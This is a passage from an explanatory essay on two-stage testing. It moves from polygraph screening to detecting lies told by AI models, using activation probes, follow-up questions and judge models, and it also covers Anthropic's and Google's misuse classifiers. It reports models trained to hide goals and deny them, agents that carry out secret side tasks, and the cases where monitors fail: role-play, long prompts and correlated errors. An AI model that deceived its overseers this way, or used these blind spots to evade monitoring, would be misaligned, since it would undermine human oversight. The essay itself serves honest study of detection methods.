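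They could not tell which of the crimes a guilty trainee had committed. The next table covers only the 77 guilty trainees, most of whom were guilty of some crimes and innocent of others. Its percentages come from the published results and again exclude the inconclusive ones.

| Crime | Judged deceptive, among those who committed it | Judged deceptive, among those who did not |
|---|---|---|
| Stealing the document | 65% | 29% |
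| Photographing equipment | 51% | 79% |
| Smashing equipment | 53% | 69% |
| All three crimes | 55% | 58% |

The examiners did fairly well on the theft, but on the other two crimes they accused a larger share of the trainees who had not committed them. Overall, they did no better than chance at telling lies from truth, judging trainees deceptive about equally often whether or not the trainees were lying about a given crime. They missed 45 per cent of the crimes that trainees had committed.

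Barland and his colleagues concluded that breaking out questions could be very misleading. A trainee who smashed the equipment might react more to the question about photographs, then truthfully pass a second test about photographs. They advised examiners who suspect deception on one issue to question the person about all the issues. They also cited a 1989 field study in which verdicts on single issues were less accurate when people lied about some issues and told the truth about others.

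The employee example shows how much asking the wrong question could weaken the second test. Suppose the first test asks about three kinds of wrongdoing, each of the 8 spies it catches is guilty of one, and the examiner picks the question for the second test no better than by chance. About 2.7 spies then face a question they have to lie about, and the other 5.3 can answer truthfully. If the second test flags 80 per cent of liars and 16 per cent of truthful people, it flags 3 of the 8 spies instead of 6.4. Even with independent errors among loyal employees, the PPV after both tests is only 1.2 per cent.

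Reactions that spread from one question to another can also harm people who are not spies. The National Research Council points out that a proper study of security screening should include employees who have committed minor security violations and lie about them. Someone who once took confidential papers home may dread every question about security. If that secret affects both tests, it is a hidden trait that makes their errors coincide, and limiting the second test to espionage may not remove its effect.

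Only 23 trainees in the experiment were innocent, and only 14 of those had a definite result, so the 21 per cent represents three people. The trainees also had much less to fear than an employee whose career is at stake. Most importantly, the examiners did no further testing of anyone who failed, so the experiment tests the premise of the follow-up procedure and not the procedure itself. The three single-issue tests, with their narrow questions, come closest to a second stage, and they did not identify the right crime either. But every trainee in that half of the experiment took all three, whatever the earlier results.

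The number of people sent to a second test also depends heavily on whether an inconclusive result counts as "not passing". If only people who clearly fail go on, 3 of the 23 innocent trainees would have taken a second test. If inconclusive results count too, the number rises to 12, while the share of guilty trainees who go on rises from 74 to 94 per cent. In a workforce of 10,000 with 10 spies, the wider rule would send about 9 spies and 5,200 loyal employees to the second test, over half the workforce, which is hard to call a small suspicious group.

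### How the polygraph profession responded

The Polygraph Institute designed a new screening test, the Test for Espionage and Sabotage. It covers only two main issues, presents each question three times and follows a standard procedure with directed-lie questions. Examiners judge the person's reactions to the test as a whole and do not try to say which answer was a lie.

Handler and his co-authors summarize three studies of the test. In the first, it correctly classified 83 per cent of guilty participants, compared with 56 and 59 per cent for two versions of an older screening test. It correctly classified 89 per cent of innocent participants, compared with 95 per cent for both older versions. In the second study, it correctly classified 83 per cent of guilty participants and 98 per cent of innocent ones. In the third, the figures were 78 and 85 per cent. The figures from all three studies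 exclude inconclusive results.

The third study's figures give a likelihood ratio of 5.2, almost the same as that of the hypothetical polygraph at its loose setting. The second study's figures give a ratio of about 40, but with a base rate of one in a thousand, even a ratio that high would produce a PPV of only 4 per cent. The new test could be a better first-stage test than the old ones, but the studies do not show how well it works on honest people who have just failed another polygraph test.

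Judging the test as a whole is a reasonable response to the findings of Barland and his colleagues, whose examiners did well at judging general guilt. But it makes the follow-up test harder to design. Handler, Nelson and Blalock accept that the evidence doesn't support using a screening polygraph to identify which question someone lied about. An examiner who follows up with narrower questions therefore has to choose them on some other basis, such as what the person said in the interview, or test every issue separately, which gives honest people more chances to fail.

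Nelson, Handler and Senter later simulated the effect of adding questions, in the American Polygraph Association's *Polygraph & Forensic Credibility Assessment* (2020). They generated 10,000 batches of 100 examinations with two, three or four relevant questions. On average, half of the simulated people were lying about at least one question. As the number of questions rose, errors tended to become more common among truthful people and less common among liars, although neither change was statistically significant on its own. We would expect this when a bad score on any question is enough to fail, because the questions then work like tests used in parallel.

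In the simulation, more than half of liars failed the test under all three scoring systems. But only the newest system, used with two questions, cleared significantly more than half of truthful people, with inconclusive results counted as not cleared. A programme that follows up inconclusive results would again have many honest people to retest.

The simulation can't show whether a second test would clear them, because it models a single examination. It also randomly assigns a lie or a truthful answer to each question independently, then generates a score typical of liars or truth-tellers. Those scores are based on examinations about one known incident, not on screening. If lying about one question changes reactions to the others, as the experiment with trainees suggests, real scores will follow a different pattern. Nelson and his co-authors did not try to identify individual lies, because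 earlier research had not supported it. They add that field practice rules do not allow examiners to report both deception and truthfulness within one examination.

More recent work in the profession also addresses base rates. In *Why Prior Probability Matters in Multiple-Issue Polygraph Screening*, Ashcroft explains a 2026 paper by Raymond Nelson on how prior probabilities affect what screening results mean, and describes screening as support for a decision rather than a simple pass or fail.

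### What happened to people who failed

The National Research Council looked for evidence about sequences of tests when it reviewed polygraph screening in 2003. At least one federal agency was already following a positive polygraph result with a second, somewhat different polygraph test. But the Council found no research on whether the polygraph should come early or late in a sequence, and no studies measuring how much the polygraph added to background checks, interviews or psychological tests. It also did not know of a more accurate test that could serve as the second stage.

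In its appendix on combining information, the Council expected dependence between tests to limit the gain from each extra one. Dependence matters as much as accuracy, so the best second test for people who have failed a polygraph may not be the one with the best published accuracy. Suppose a check of financial records flags 60 per cent of spies and 20 per cent of loyal employees, a likelihood ratio of only 3, but its errors are unrelated to fear. After a failed polygraph, it would raise the PPV to about 1.5 per cent, twice what the second polygraph achieved when half of the false positives came from lasting fear, even though the polygraph is more accurate on its own.

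Measuring the dependence would take a large study. If a polygraph flags 16 per cent of honest people, researchers would need about 625 honest volunteers to find 100 who fail, and they could use only those 100 to measure how often the second test repeats the error. According to the appendix, medical studies of this kind usually have at least several hundred people in each group, but polygraph researchers rarely have that many confirmed cases of deception.

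At many agencies, the second stage was supposed to be a detailed investigation. Department of Energy rules barred managers from punishing an employee solely because of a polygraph result. The Council understood that the department's further investigations almost always cleared people who had failed, except those who had made admissions or confessed during the examination.

Either excellent or very poor investigations could have produced this record. In the earlier example, an excellent investigation of 1,606 people clears 98.6 per cent of them, because nearly all are loyal, and one so poor that it never finds a spy clears all 1,606. The record suggests that the investigations repeated few of the polygraph's false accusations, but it provides very little evidence about whether they would have caught a spy who did not confess.

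Admissions are useful when they are true and lead to facts that investigators can check. Security officials told the Council that the polygraph uncovered more disqualifying behaviour than background checks did. But people may confess because they believe the machine works, even if it does not. Confessions are therefore weak evidence that the polygraph can identify liars who stay silent.

The Council also asked several times for the department's manual on combining polygraph results with other evidence. Officials first said that the manual was privileged, and later that they were still preparing it. The Council concluded that officials combined the evidence informally, using their own judgment. Nobody can calculate a combined false positive rate for such a procedure, because each official may use a different rule for counting someone as positive.

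Follow-up can also be inconclusive. A commission led by William Webster, a former director of the FBI, reported that the CIA once had several hundred unresolved polygraph cases. The officers were in effect suspended, some for years, and the effect on morale was devastating. The calculations omit such cases because they count everyone who takes the second test as either cleared or confirmed.

Some agencies reduced the problem by flagging few people at the first stage. Of 8,784 counterintelligence polygraph examinations that the Department of Defense reported in 2001, 290, or about 3 per cent, produced significant reactions or substantive information. The imaginary polygraph flags about the same share of people at its middle cut-off, where it misses half of the spies. Real polygraphs probably miss more. Flagging so few people means that shared errors can harm fewer loyal employees, but also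 that most of the spies never reach the second stage.

The FBI's figures are harder to compare. After the arrest of Robert Hanssen, an agent who had spied for Moscow, the bureau's director said that fewer than 1 per cent of about 700 staff tested still had unresolved results. That figure counts only the people left after follow-up, so it can't be used to work out how many failed at first or why the others were cleared.

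### Examiners who already know whom to suspect

Examiners who know an earlier verdict tend to repeat it, and the National Research Council describes how this can make a polygraph test seem more reliable. If examiners judge a chart separately, averaging their judgments removes some individual mistakes, but their disagreements make the test seem unreliable. Showing each examiner the earlier verdicts removes most of the disagreements and most of the benefit of averaging.

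Detailed scoring instructions can have a similar effect. If nobody knows the best way to score a chart, a precise but mistaken rule will make every examiner misread it in the same way. Examiners without the rule would also make mistakes, but in different directions, and averaging their scores could remove many of them. Examiners who follow the mistaken rule will still do well in quality control that checks only for agreement.

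A television demonstration in 1986 showed how strongly an examiner's expectations can affect a polygraph result. The American programme *60 Minutes* hired examiners from different firms to find out which employee of a photography magazine had stolen a camera, although no camera had been stolen. The programme told each examiner that a different employee was the likely thief, and each examiner concluded that the employee named was lying.

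A demonstration with a few examiners cannot show how often this happens in real screening, but it shows that hiring another firm with its own equipment is not enough to make errors independent. The mistakes were easy to recognize because the examiners accused different people. In a screening programme, every follow-up examiner would hear the same name, so the same bias would produce matching verdicts that would look like confirmation.

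Hiding the first result from the person who scores a chart may not be enough, because the expectations of the examiner who ran the test may already have affected the chart. The Council describes a polygraph examination as a complex interaction between the examiner, the instrument and the person taking the test. An examiner who expects guilt might ask the relevant question in a sharper tone or discuss it for longer beforehand, and a frightened person will react to that treatment.

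One study of the Test for Espionage and Sabotage, which also looked at examiner bias, divided the work between two examiners in half of the examinations. One conducted the preliminary interview and the other ran the test, and the two then evaluated the data separately. In a follow-up programme, the second examiner could work from a fixed list of questions without hearing about the interview. The Council's suggestion of having both a computer and an independent person score the charts would help with bias in scoring, but neither could undo the effects of how the examination was conducted.

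### Testing two people once each

Polygraph examiners also combine two results in paired testing, where two people who give contradictory accounts of the same event each take a test. An employee might say that a manager ordered her to falsify a report, while the manager denies it. If one passes and the other fails, the two results support each other.

In *Meta-Analytic Survey of Criterion Accuracy of Validated Polygraph Techniques*, Gougler, Nelson and colleagues describe the standards that the American Polygraph Association introduced for its members in 2012. Techniques for paired testing need an average accuracy of at least 86 per cent, compared with 90 per cent for tests meant as evidence and 80 per cent for investigations. No more than 20 per cent of results may be inconclusive.

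An accuracy of 86 per cent is enough for strong conclusions if exactly one of the two people is lying, each is equally likely to be the liar, and the tests' errors are independent. Both tests are then right in 74 per cent of pairs (0.86 × 0.86) and both wrong in about 2 per cent (0.14 × 0.14). When one person passes and the other fails, the probability that the one who failed is the liar is therefore 97 per cent (74 ÷ 76). In the other 24 per cent of pairs, both people pass or both fail, and the results do not show whom to believe.

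This result is strong partly because of the base rate. Each person starts with a 50 per cent chance of being the liar, while an employee in the screening example starts with a one in a thousand chance. Paired testing also avoids one of the main causes of shared errors in follow-up tests, because a person who fails every polygraph takes only one of the two tests. If both people are unusually nervous, both will probably fail, which doesn't show who is lying but also doesn't single out the wrong person.

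When one of two people is lying, the tests identify the wrong one if the honest person fails and the liar passes. An examiner who has already decided whom to believe could cause both errors. If the two tests' errors always coincided, one person would always pass and the other would always fail, but the results would identify the liar only 86 per cent of the time, no better than one test. With a correlation of about 0.4 between the errors, opposite results would identify the liar 92 per cent of the time.

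The first assumption can also fail, because people can contradict each other without lying, as when two witnesses sincerely remember a conversation differently. If this is true of one pair in five, and each sincere person has a 14 per cent chance of failing, then when one person passes and the other fails, the one who fails is lying only 90 per cent of the time, even if the errors are independent. A second examiner who didn't know the first result would not correct this mistake, since both witnesses believe what they are saying.

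## Probes and behavioural checks as two stages of an AI honesty test

As with people, researchers can test an AI model's honesty by measuring what happens inside it or by examining what it says. A probe is a small classifier that uses numbers from inside the model, while a behavioural check uses only the text the model writes. Probes take almost no compute to run, so a probe is the obvious choice for the screen, with a slower behavioural check as the confirmatory test.

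### Training a probe

A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, processes text through a series of layers. For each token (a word or part of a word), every layer produces thousands of numbers, called activations, which the next layer uses. A probe uses the activations to calculate a score for deception.

Most recent work starts from *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), by Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, train probes by the same method:

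1. They take about 200 short factual statements and pair each one with two instructions. One tells the model to pretend to be an honest person, and the other to pretend to be a deceptive person. The statement itself is the same in both versions.
2. They run both versions through the model and record the activations at one layer. They leave out the last five tokens, so the recording stops at a point like "The blue whale is the...", before the sentence has become true or false. The activations then differ only because of the instruction.
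3. They fit a logistic regression, which gives each activation a weight so that the weighted sum is high after the deceptive instruction and low after the honest one. The probe's score for a whole answer is the average over its tokens.

The probe then needs a cut-off score. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) run the probe on the model's answers to Alpaca, a public collection of everyday requests, and set the cut-off so that only 1 per cent of those answers exceed it. This sets the false positive rate at 1 per cent for everyday requests, but the rate can be much higher for other honest text. Natarajan and colleagues report that such probes often flag fiction and role-play, in which a model writes false sentences without trying to mislead anyone.

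A probe adds little computation because the model has to compute its activations anyway. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a probe on every layer of a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate model with 4 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, needs about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many. But only someone with access to the activations can use a probe, which usually means the model's developer or anyone running a model whose weights are public.

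### Four kinds of behavioural check

The simplest check is a follow-up question, such as "Did you lie in your last message?" But a model that has just lied may lie again. Pacchiardi and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem by asking 50 yes-or-no questions unrelated to the suspected lie. They recorded how strongly the model leaned towards "yes" or "no" on each, and trained a classifier to recognize the pattern of answers that tends to follow a lie.

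Another check repeats or rephrases the original question without whatever gave the model a reason to lie. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, asked models each multiple-choice question ten times and kept only the questions a model answered the same way every time. They then added a hint that pointed to a different answer. If the model switched, they counted its new answer as a falsehood, because they already knew what it believed.

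A third check compares a statement with what the model says elsewhere. MASK, a set of honesty tests, pressures a model to contradict a fact and uses a separate question to find out what it believes. Liars' Bench, a large collection of honest and lying answers, also relies on such comparisons. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) trains its probes on transcripts from Liars' Bench. In these transcripts, a reply is a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement that it otherwise gets right.

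Researchers rarely publish error rates for repeated questions and comparisons, because they use these tests to decide which answers to label as lies. A test will always match labels that it was used to create, even though those labels can be wrong about the model. One part of Liars' Bench records a lie when a model answers a question correctly in harmless contexts but incorrectly when the question looks dangerous. When Cooney and colleagues used another model to check the official answers, its results conflicted with 34 per cent of the labels on supposed lies and 13 per cent of those on honest answers. Some of the supposed lies may have been correct answers that a faulty answer key marked as wrong.

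In the last check, a second model judges the transcript. Cooney and colleagues used GPT-5.5 Pro, which rated on a scale of 0 to 10 how confident it was that the first model was lying, and they counted a rating of 8 or more as a lie. The judge received the first model's chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before answering, but not any instruction telling the first model to lie.

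### How accurate is each test?

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported a sensitivity of at least 96 per cent at a false positive rate of 1 per cent. The deceptive answers came from a model playing a role in a fictional scenario, and they were compared with ordinary, honest answers. When Cooney and colleagues repeated the work, they found that the published code had set the cut-off using individual token scores pooled across all the answers, instead of each answer's average score. With the cut-off corrected, sensitivity on the role-playing scenarios fell to 73.2 per cent.

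Suppose a model gives a million answers and one in a thousand is a lie. At the corrected rate, the probe flags 732 of the 1,000 lies and 9,990 honest answers, a PPV of 6.8 per cent. At the original rate, the PPV would be 8.8 per cent. The correction raises the number of missed lies from 40 to 268 but lowers the PPV by only two percentage points, because more than 90 per cent of the flagged answers are honest at either rate. A second test would have to examine only the 10,700 or so flagged answers instead of a million.

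Cooney and colleagues also tested detectors on a wider range of lies. In one set, they told models either to be honest or to lie about trivia questions the models could answer, and compared the lies with truthful answers to the same questions. In a harder set, they trained models to act on a hidden belief and deny having it. For example, one model believed that its user was female and chose French word endings to match, but claimed not to know the user's gender. They compared these denials with truthful answers to similar questions, such as whether the model knew the user's age.

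They reported balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity. Guessing would score 0.5. The table gives medians. The judge's figure for prompted lies and the figures in the last column are calculated from the published results.

| Test | Balanced accuracy on prompted lies | Balanced accuracy on trained lies | Sensitivity minus false positive rate on trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|
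| Probe trained on paired instructions | 0.85 | 0.52 | 4 points |
| Probe used while the model answers "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 30 points |
| Fifty unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0 points |
| Judge with access to the chain of thought | 0.95 | 0.82 | 64 points |

The ordinary probe flagged trained lies hardly more often than honest answers. Its scores still partly separated the two, with an area under the curve of 0.75, but the cut-off, set using everyday requests, was in the wrong place.

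The judge did best, partly because the researchers kept only lies that were visible in the chain of thought. It did far worse on Llama 3.3 and three older Gemma models, which do not write out their reasoning before they answer. Its balanced accuracy on prompted lies from these models was between 0.52 and 0.60. A wrong answer to a trivia question looks the same whether the model is lying or mistaken.

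Direct questioning can also work poorly. Cooney and colleagues put yes-or-no questions to Llama 3.3 and to a version of it that other researchers had trained to pursue a hidden objective. The altered model should have confessed on eleven of the questions but did so on only three. The original model, which had nothing to confess, confessed on four. Eleven questions are too few for a reliable error rate, but in a larger test the original model falsely confessed to four kinds of hidden behaviour in 17.5 to 20 per cent of answers. Two newer Qwen models did so in no more than 2.5 per cent.

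### Results on more varied lies

A probe's accuracy depends heavily on whether the lies it is tested on resemble those in its training data. Natarajan and colleagues tested the standard probe on lies and honest answers from ten datasets, including some from MASK and Liars' Bench. The average area under the curve was 0.69. It was 0.98 for a game in which the model had to convince someone of a falsehood, but only 0.37 for answers given under pressure to contradict known facts. A value below 0.5 means that honest answers usually scored higher than lies, so a positive result on that dataset would be evidence of honesty.

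Changing the paired instructions to match the type of lie raised the average to 0.80, although the researchers chose the best instructions for each set after seeing the results. Probes trained on examples from the same set as the test reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten sets. The activations therefore contain plenty of information about these lies, but a probe trained on different lies often misses it. According to Cooney and colleagues, Liars' Bench found that both probes and follow-up questions performed close to chance in many of its settings.

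Hollinsworth and colleagues tried to solve this problem with much more varied training data. They collected 163,016 transcripts, half of them containing a "knowing falsehood" (a statement the model believes to be false). They also used larger probes. At test time, they usually added a follow-up question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared the probe's scores for "yes" and "no". This makes the test partly a behavioural check, even though the researchers supply the answers.

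One of their tests involved AI agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools. Some agents were told to pursue a secret second task. The researchers counted an agent's steps as deceptive once it had started on the secret task, and compared them with earlier steps and all the steps of honest agents. The best probes had an area under the curve of 0.987, against 0.977 for the best model that judged the transcript without seeing the agent's reasoning. The gap was wider at a false positive rate of 1 per cent, where the best probe on the largest Qwen model flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the deceptive steps than a judge based on another model, Kimi K3. The researchers set these cut-offs on the test data itself, so the false positive rate could differ in real use.

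Another recent test shows how much the cut-off matters. *AgentDecept* (2026) used a probe to distinguish false statements by agents based on Google's Gemini models from neutral turns in the conversation. The area under the curve was 0.979, but the probe caught only 56.8 per cent of the deceptive transcripts at a false positive rate of 2 per cent, and 18.9 per cent at 1 per cent.

The sensitivity of 56.8 per cent refers to whole transcripts and the false positive rate of 2 per cent to single turns, so dividing one by the other would not give a likelihood ratio. If errors were independent across turns, about a third of honest 20-turn transcripts would trigger at least one false alarm. The activations also came from a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, which processed Gemini's transcripts afterwards. They can reflect the content of the transcripts, but not what Gemini believed.

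The table below lists the sensitivities published with a corresponding false positive rate. The last two rows come from a model that Hollinsworth and colleagues trained to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud provider and deny doing so.

| Test | What counted as a lie | Honest comparison | Sensitivity | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard probe, corrected cut-off | Deceptive answers in role-play | Ordinary answers | 73% | 1% |
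| Probe on agents' transcripts | False statements by agents | Neutral turns | 57% | 2% per turn |
| The same probe, stricter cut-off | False statements by agents | Neutral turns | 19% | 1% per turn |
| Probe with follow-up question, business customers | Denying a hidden goal | Denying goals the model lacks | 94% | 2% |
| The same probe, free users | Denying the same goal | Denying goals the model lacks | 2% | 2% |

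For this model, the probe could separate true from false denials when the user was a business customer, but not when the user had a free account. Across all eight models with hidden goals, the probe's median area under the curve was 0.908. The probabilities the models assigned to "yes" and "no" when asked about their honesty worked equally well, at 0.913. In these newer models, a simple follow-up question is about as informative as a complex probe, provided that the tester measures the probability of each answer rather than just taking the model's answer.

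### Two-stage systems for detecting misuse

AI companies already use probes as the first of two stages to detect harmful requests rather than lies. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, found that a linear probe, which adds almost no computation, could match the performance of a separate classifier 2 per cent of the size of the main model. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) tests probes on conversations in which a mistake could seriously harm the user, and recommends them as a first stage.

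The best-documented systems come from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and block attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In the latest version, a probe monitors every conversation. If the probe's score passes a threshold, a classifier based on a small Claude model also scores the conversation. The system then combines the two scores, weighting the probe at 55 per cent and the classifier at 45 per cent.

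Cunningham and colleagues compare four systems. People tried to get each system to answer eight dangerous questions, and an attack counted as a serious vulnerability if it obtained detailed answers to more than five.

| System | Share of traffic sent to second stage | Computing cost (older system = 100) | Share of real traffic refused | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
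| Older system, separate classifiers for requests and answers | None | 100 | 0.073% | 0.019 |
| One larger classifier for everything | None | 150 | 0.038% | 0.009 |
| Small classifier, then larger one | About 10% | 27.8 | 0.036% | 0.009 |
| Probe, then classifier | About 5.5% | 3.5 | 0.050% | 0.005 |

The probe-first system uses about one-fortieth as much computation as the single larger classifier. Most of the saving over the earlier two-stage system comes from the first stage, because the small classifier that screened all traffic accounted for 77 per cent of that system's computation. In *next generation constitutional classifiers*, Anthropic puts the added computation at about 1 per cent, compared with 23.7 per cent for its first classifiers.

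The probe flags 5.5 per cent of traffic for the second stage, and the system refuses 0.05 per cent of all traffic, so the second stage clears more than 99 per cent of flagged conversations. The false positive rate is at most about 0.05 per cent, since some of the refused requests are presumably harmful.

The evidence on missed attacks is weaker. The last row of the table is based on one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts, and the single-classifier row is based on two in 226,000, so the difference could easily be chance. A separate test compared the stages at the same refusal rate, using about 7,000 recorded exchanges from earlier attacks. The probe alone let about 1.4 per cent of attacks succeed, almost as few as the classifier, and combining their scores did better than either alone.

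In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe a similar design at Google DeepMind for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. The second stage is Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model prompted to classify the request.

| Type of error | Probe alone | Gemini 2.5 Flash alone |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short requests wrongly flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |
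| Legitimate short cybersecurity questions wrongly flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Short attacks missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks using known tricks missed | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks hidden in a story missed | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| Overall weighted error | 2.64% | 2.04% |

The overall figure also covers long prompts and conversations, and gives most weight to false alarms on ordinary traffic. When the probe passed about 8 per cent of cases to Flash, the combined system had a lower overall error than either stage alone, although the error bars were wide. According to the paper, a combined system can beat Flash at about one-fiftieth of its cost. Such a system must pass on fewer than 8 per cent of cases, or mostly short ones, because running Flash on 8 per cent of average cases would cost at least one-twelfth as much as running it on all of them.

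Neither system uses strict series testing. Google's probe clears requests with low scores, flags those with high scores and sends only uncertain cases to Flash, so a harmless request with a very high probe score never gets a second test. In Anthropic's system, every flagged conversation goes to the classifier, but the final decision also uses the probe's score, so a very high probe score can outweigh a somewhat lower classifier score.

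Probes for misuse also fail when the prompts they monitor change. Kramár and colleagues trained a simple linear probe on short prompts. It missed 14 per cent of short attacks but 99 per cent of attacks placed in very long prompts. Better probe designs largely fixed the problem, but only after the researchers had found it by testing long prompts that contained known attacks.

### Why lies are harder to confirm

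In misuse detection, the second stage can be more accurate than the first because the evidence is in the text. Experts can usually tell whether a message asks for help with a cyberattack, so they can label thousands of examples, and a more capable model can learn to make finer distinctions. Honesty can't always be judged from the text, because the same sentence can be honest from one model and a lie from another. Hollinsworth and colleagues demonstrated this with two models that both denied having a hidden goal that only one of them had. A judge that has only the denial cannot tell the two models apart, however capable it is.

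Some lies can be detected from the text alone. If a software tool reports that a test failed and the agent tells its user that the test passed, a judge with the full transcript can compare the two statements. Two-stage misuse detection is a reasonable analogy for such cases, but a poor one for lies about what a model knows, believes or intends, unless the model reveals the truth in its reasoning or in another conversation.

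Researchers also need examples of honest and deceptive answers to measure how well either stage works. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that nobody yet has suitable examples of strategic deception, in which a model deliberately creates a false belief to achieve a goal. A model that plays a deceptive character may only be following instructions. A model trained to give false answers may do so automatically, and a prompt meant to make a model lie may instead change what it believes.

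The model that steers customers to a cloud provider shows the last of these problems. The probe flagged only 2 per cent of its denials to free users. The probe may have failed, but the researchers had trained the model to behave normally with free users, and they suggest that in this role it may "believe" that it has no hidden goal. If so, its denials were sincere and the low flag rate was correct.

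No one appears to have published an evaluation, on deception itself, of a two-stage system in which a probe screens answers and a behavioural check tests only those it flags. The closest work is by Parrack and colleagues (2025), who, according to Natarajan and colleagues, compared a transcript judge combined with a probe against the judge alone. That comparison measures how much the probe adds to the judge. A developer deciding whether to use the judge as a confirmatory test would need to know how often the judge would clear honest answers that the probe had flagged. This depends on whether the two make the same mistakes.

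## Whether probes and behavioural checks fail on the same cases

Probes and behavioural checks use different information, but indirect evidence suggests that they share some errors, especially on role-play and other unusual text. No one seems to have measured the overlap directly. Even a small overlap would matter, because honest responses usually far outnumber lies.

### A million responses

Suppose a model gives a million responses, 1,000 of which are lies. A probe with a sensitivity of 95 per cent and a false positive rate of 1 per cent screens them all. It flags 950 lies and 9,990 honest responses, so 8.7 per cent of the responses it flags are lies.

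A judge model then checks the flagged responses. Across all responses, the judge flags 80 per cent of lies and 2 per cent of honest responses. If the two tests' errors are independent, it confirms 760 of the lies and wrongly flags about 200 honest responses, and the PPV rises to 79 per cent.

Now suppose that the judge flags 20 per cent of the honest responses that the probe flagged, but still flags 2 per cent of honest responses overall. The final list then contains 760 lies and 1,998 honest responses, a PPV of 28 per cent. The correlation (phi) between the two tests' errors on honest responses is only 0.13.

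| Second-stage false positive rate | Phi among honest responses | Honest responses on the final list | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (independent) | 0 | 200 | 79% |
| 5% | 0.02 | 500 | 60% |
| 10% | 0.06 | 999 | 43% |
| 20% | 0.13 | 1,998 | 28% |
| 50% | 0.34 | 4,995 | 13% |
| 100% | 0.70 | 9,990 | 7% |

With complete overlap, the PPV is lower than with the probe alone.

A rare kind of text could cause an overlap of 20 per cent. Suppose that one honest response in 200 is fiction, that each test flags 60 per cent of fiction, and that the tests otherwise err independently. The judge would then wrongly flag about 1,920 of the 9,990 honest responses that the first test flagged, and 1,800 of those would be fiction. Each test's overall false positive rate would not change.

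### Evidence that the errors differ

A probe can catch some lies that a judge can't, because they leave no trace in the text. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested this with 90 politically sensitive questions, to which models developed in China often give false answers. They imagined an overseer whose only judges were other Chinese models, which would not flag those answers. They labelled the answers with a Claude model without the same censorship, and kept only those it rated clearly truthful or clearly deceptive. The probes had an area under the curve of at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest.

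This is good evidence that the two methods miss different lies, but that is a disadvantage in series testing, because a judge that can't detect a lie will clear it even if the probe correctly flagged it. The result also provides little evidence about which honest responses both methods would wrongly flag.

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* reports that adding a text classifier to a probe improved the results even when the classifier was the weaker of the two, and concludes that they make different types of errors. The improvement shows that their errors are not identical, but they could still overlap much more than independent errors would. The task was also to recognize high-stakes conversations, not lies.

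Parrack and colleagues compared how well a judge detects deception with and without a probe's score. Any gain from adding the probe might come from catching more lies rather than clearing more honest responses, so the comparison would not give the second-stage false positive rate.

Hollinsworth and colleagues describe the overall evidence as mixed. They cite Parrack and colleagues among the studies in which probes did at least as well as text-based monitors, but they also cite a study in which access to a model's internals did not help an AI agent audit the model.

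### Role-play and disobedience

If role-play confuses both probes and behavioural checks, they will err on the same cases. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) examines how probes respond to role-play. The researchers told three language models to adopt 15 characters with false beliefs, including a flat-earther and an astronomer who thinks the Sun circles the Earth. For each question, they collected a false answer from the character and a true one from the model acting as an ordinary assistant. The dataset contains 8,916 responses.

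Most earlier probes separated the true and false answers fairly well, but they could have done so just by detecting the instruction to play a character. The researchers therefore placed both answers after that instruction. The table shows the areas under the curve for Llama 3.3, several of which are below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

| Probe | True answers from the ordinary assistant | True answers placed after the character instruction | Truth conflicts with a formatting instruction |
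|---|---|---|---|
| Standard probe trained on paired instructions | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Probe used while the model answers "did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Probe trained on a large set of paired honest and dishonest replies | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| New probe by von Klinski and colleagues | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

Most earlier probes seem to have learned to detect disobedience, which often accompanies dishonesty in their training data. This may be one reason for the failures. For the test in the last column, the researchers asked for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, then compared a correct answer in round brackets with a wrong answer in square brackets. Most of the earlier probes rated the correct answer as more deceptive.

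A judge that checks the sum should clear the correct answer, so this error need not carry over to that check, though it might carry over to a follow-up question. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked AI agents, among other questions, whether they had done anything the user had not requested. An agent that exceeded its instructions and openly reported it could fail both a probe that responds to disobedience and a check based on that question.

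Sarcasm and recitation cause similar trouble. *Position* (2026) tested Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probes on honest text that merely looked deceptive, and found that they often had high false positive rates. A judge that sees the whole conversation should usually recognize sarcasm, but it may do worse with only a short extract.

In the cyberattack detector built by Kramár and colleagues, the probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash both wrongly flagged legitimate cybersecurity questions far more often than ordinary short requests. Suppose that one harmless request in 100 is a cybersecurity question and the two models' errors are independent within each kind of request. At the published rates, Flash would then wrongly flag 1.5 per cent of the harmless requests that the probe flagged, compared with 0.44 per cent of all harmless requests. The mixture of requests alone would make both models wrongly flag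 the same request about 3.5 times as often as if their errors were independent across all harmless requests. If they also tended to make errors on the same requests within each kind, the figure would be higher.

### Doubtful labels and recognized tests

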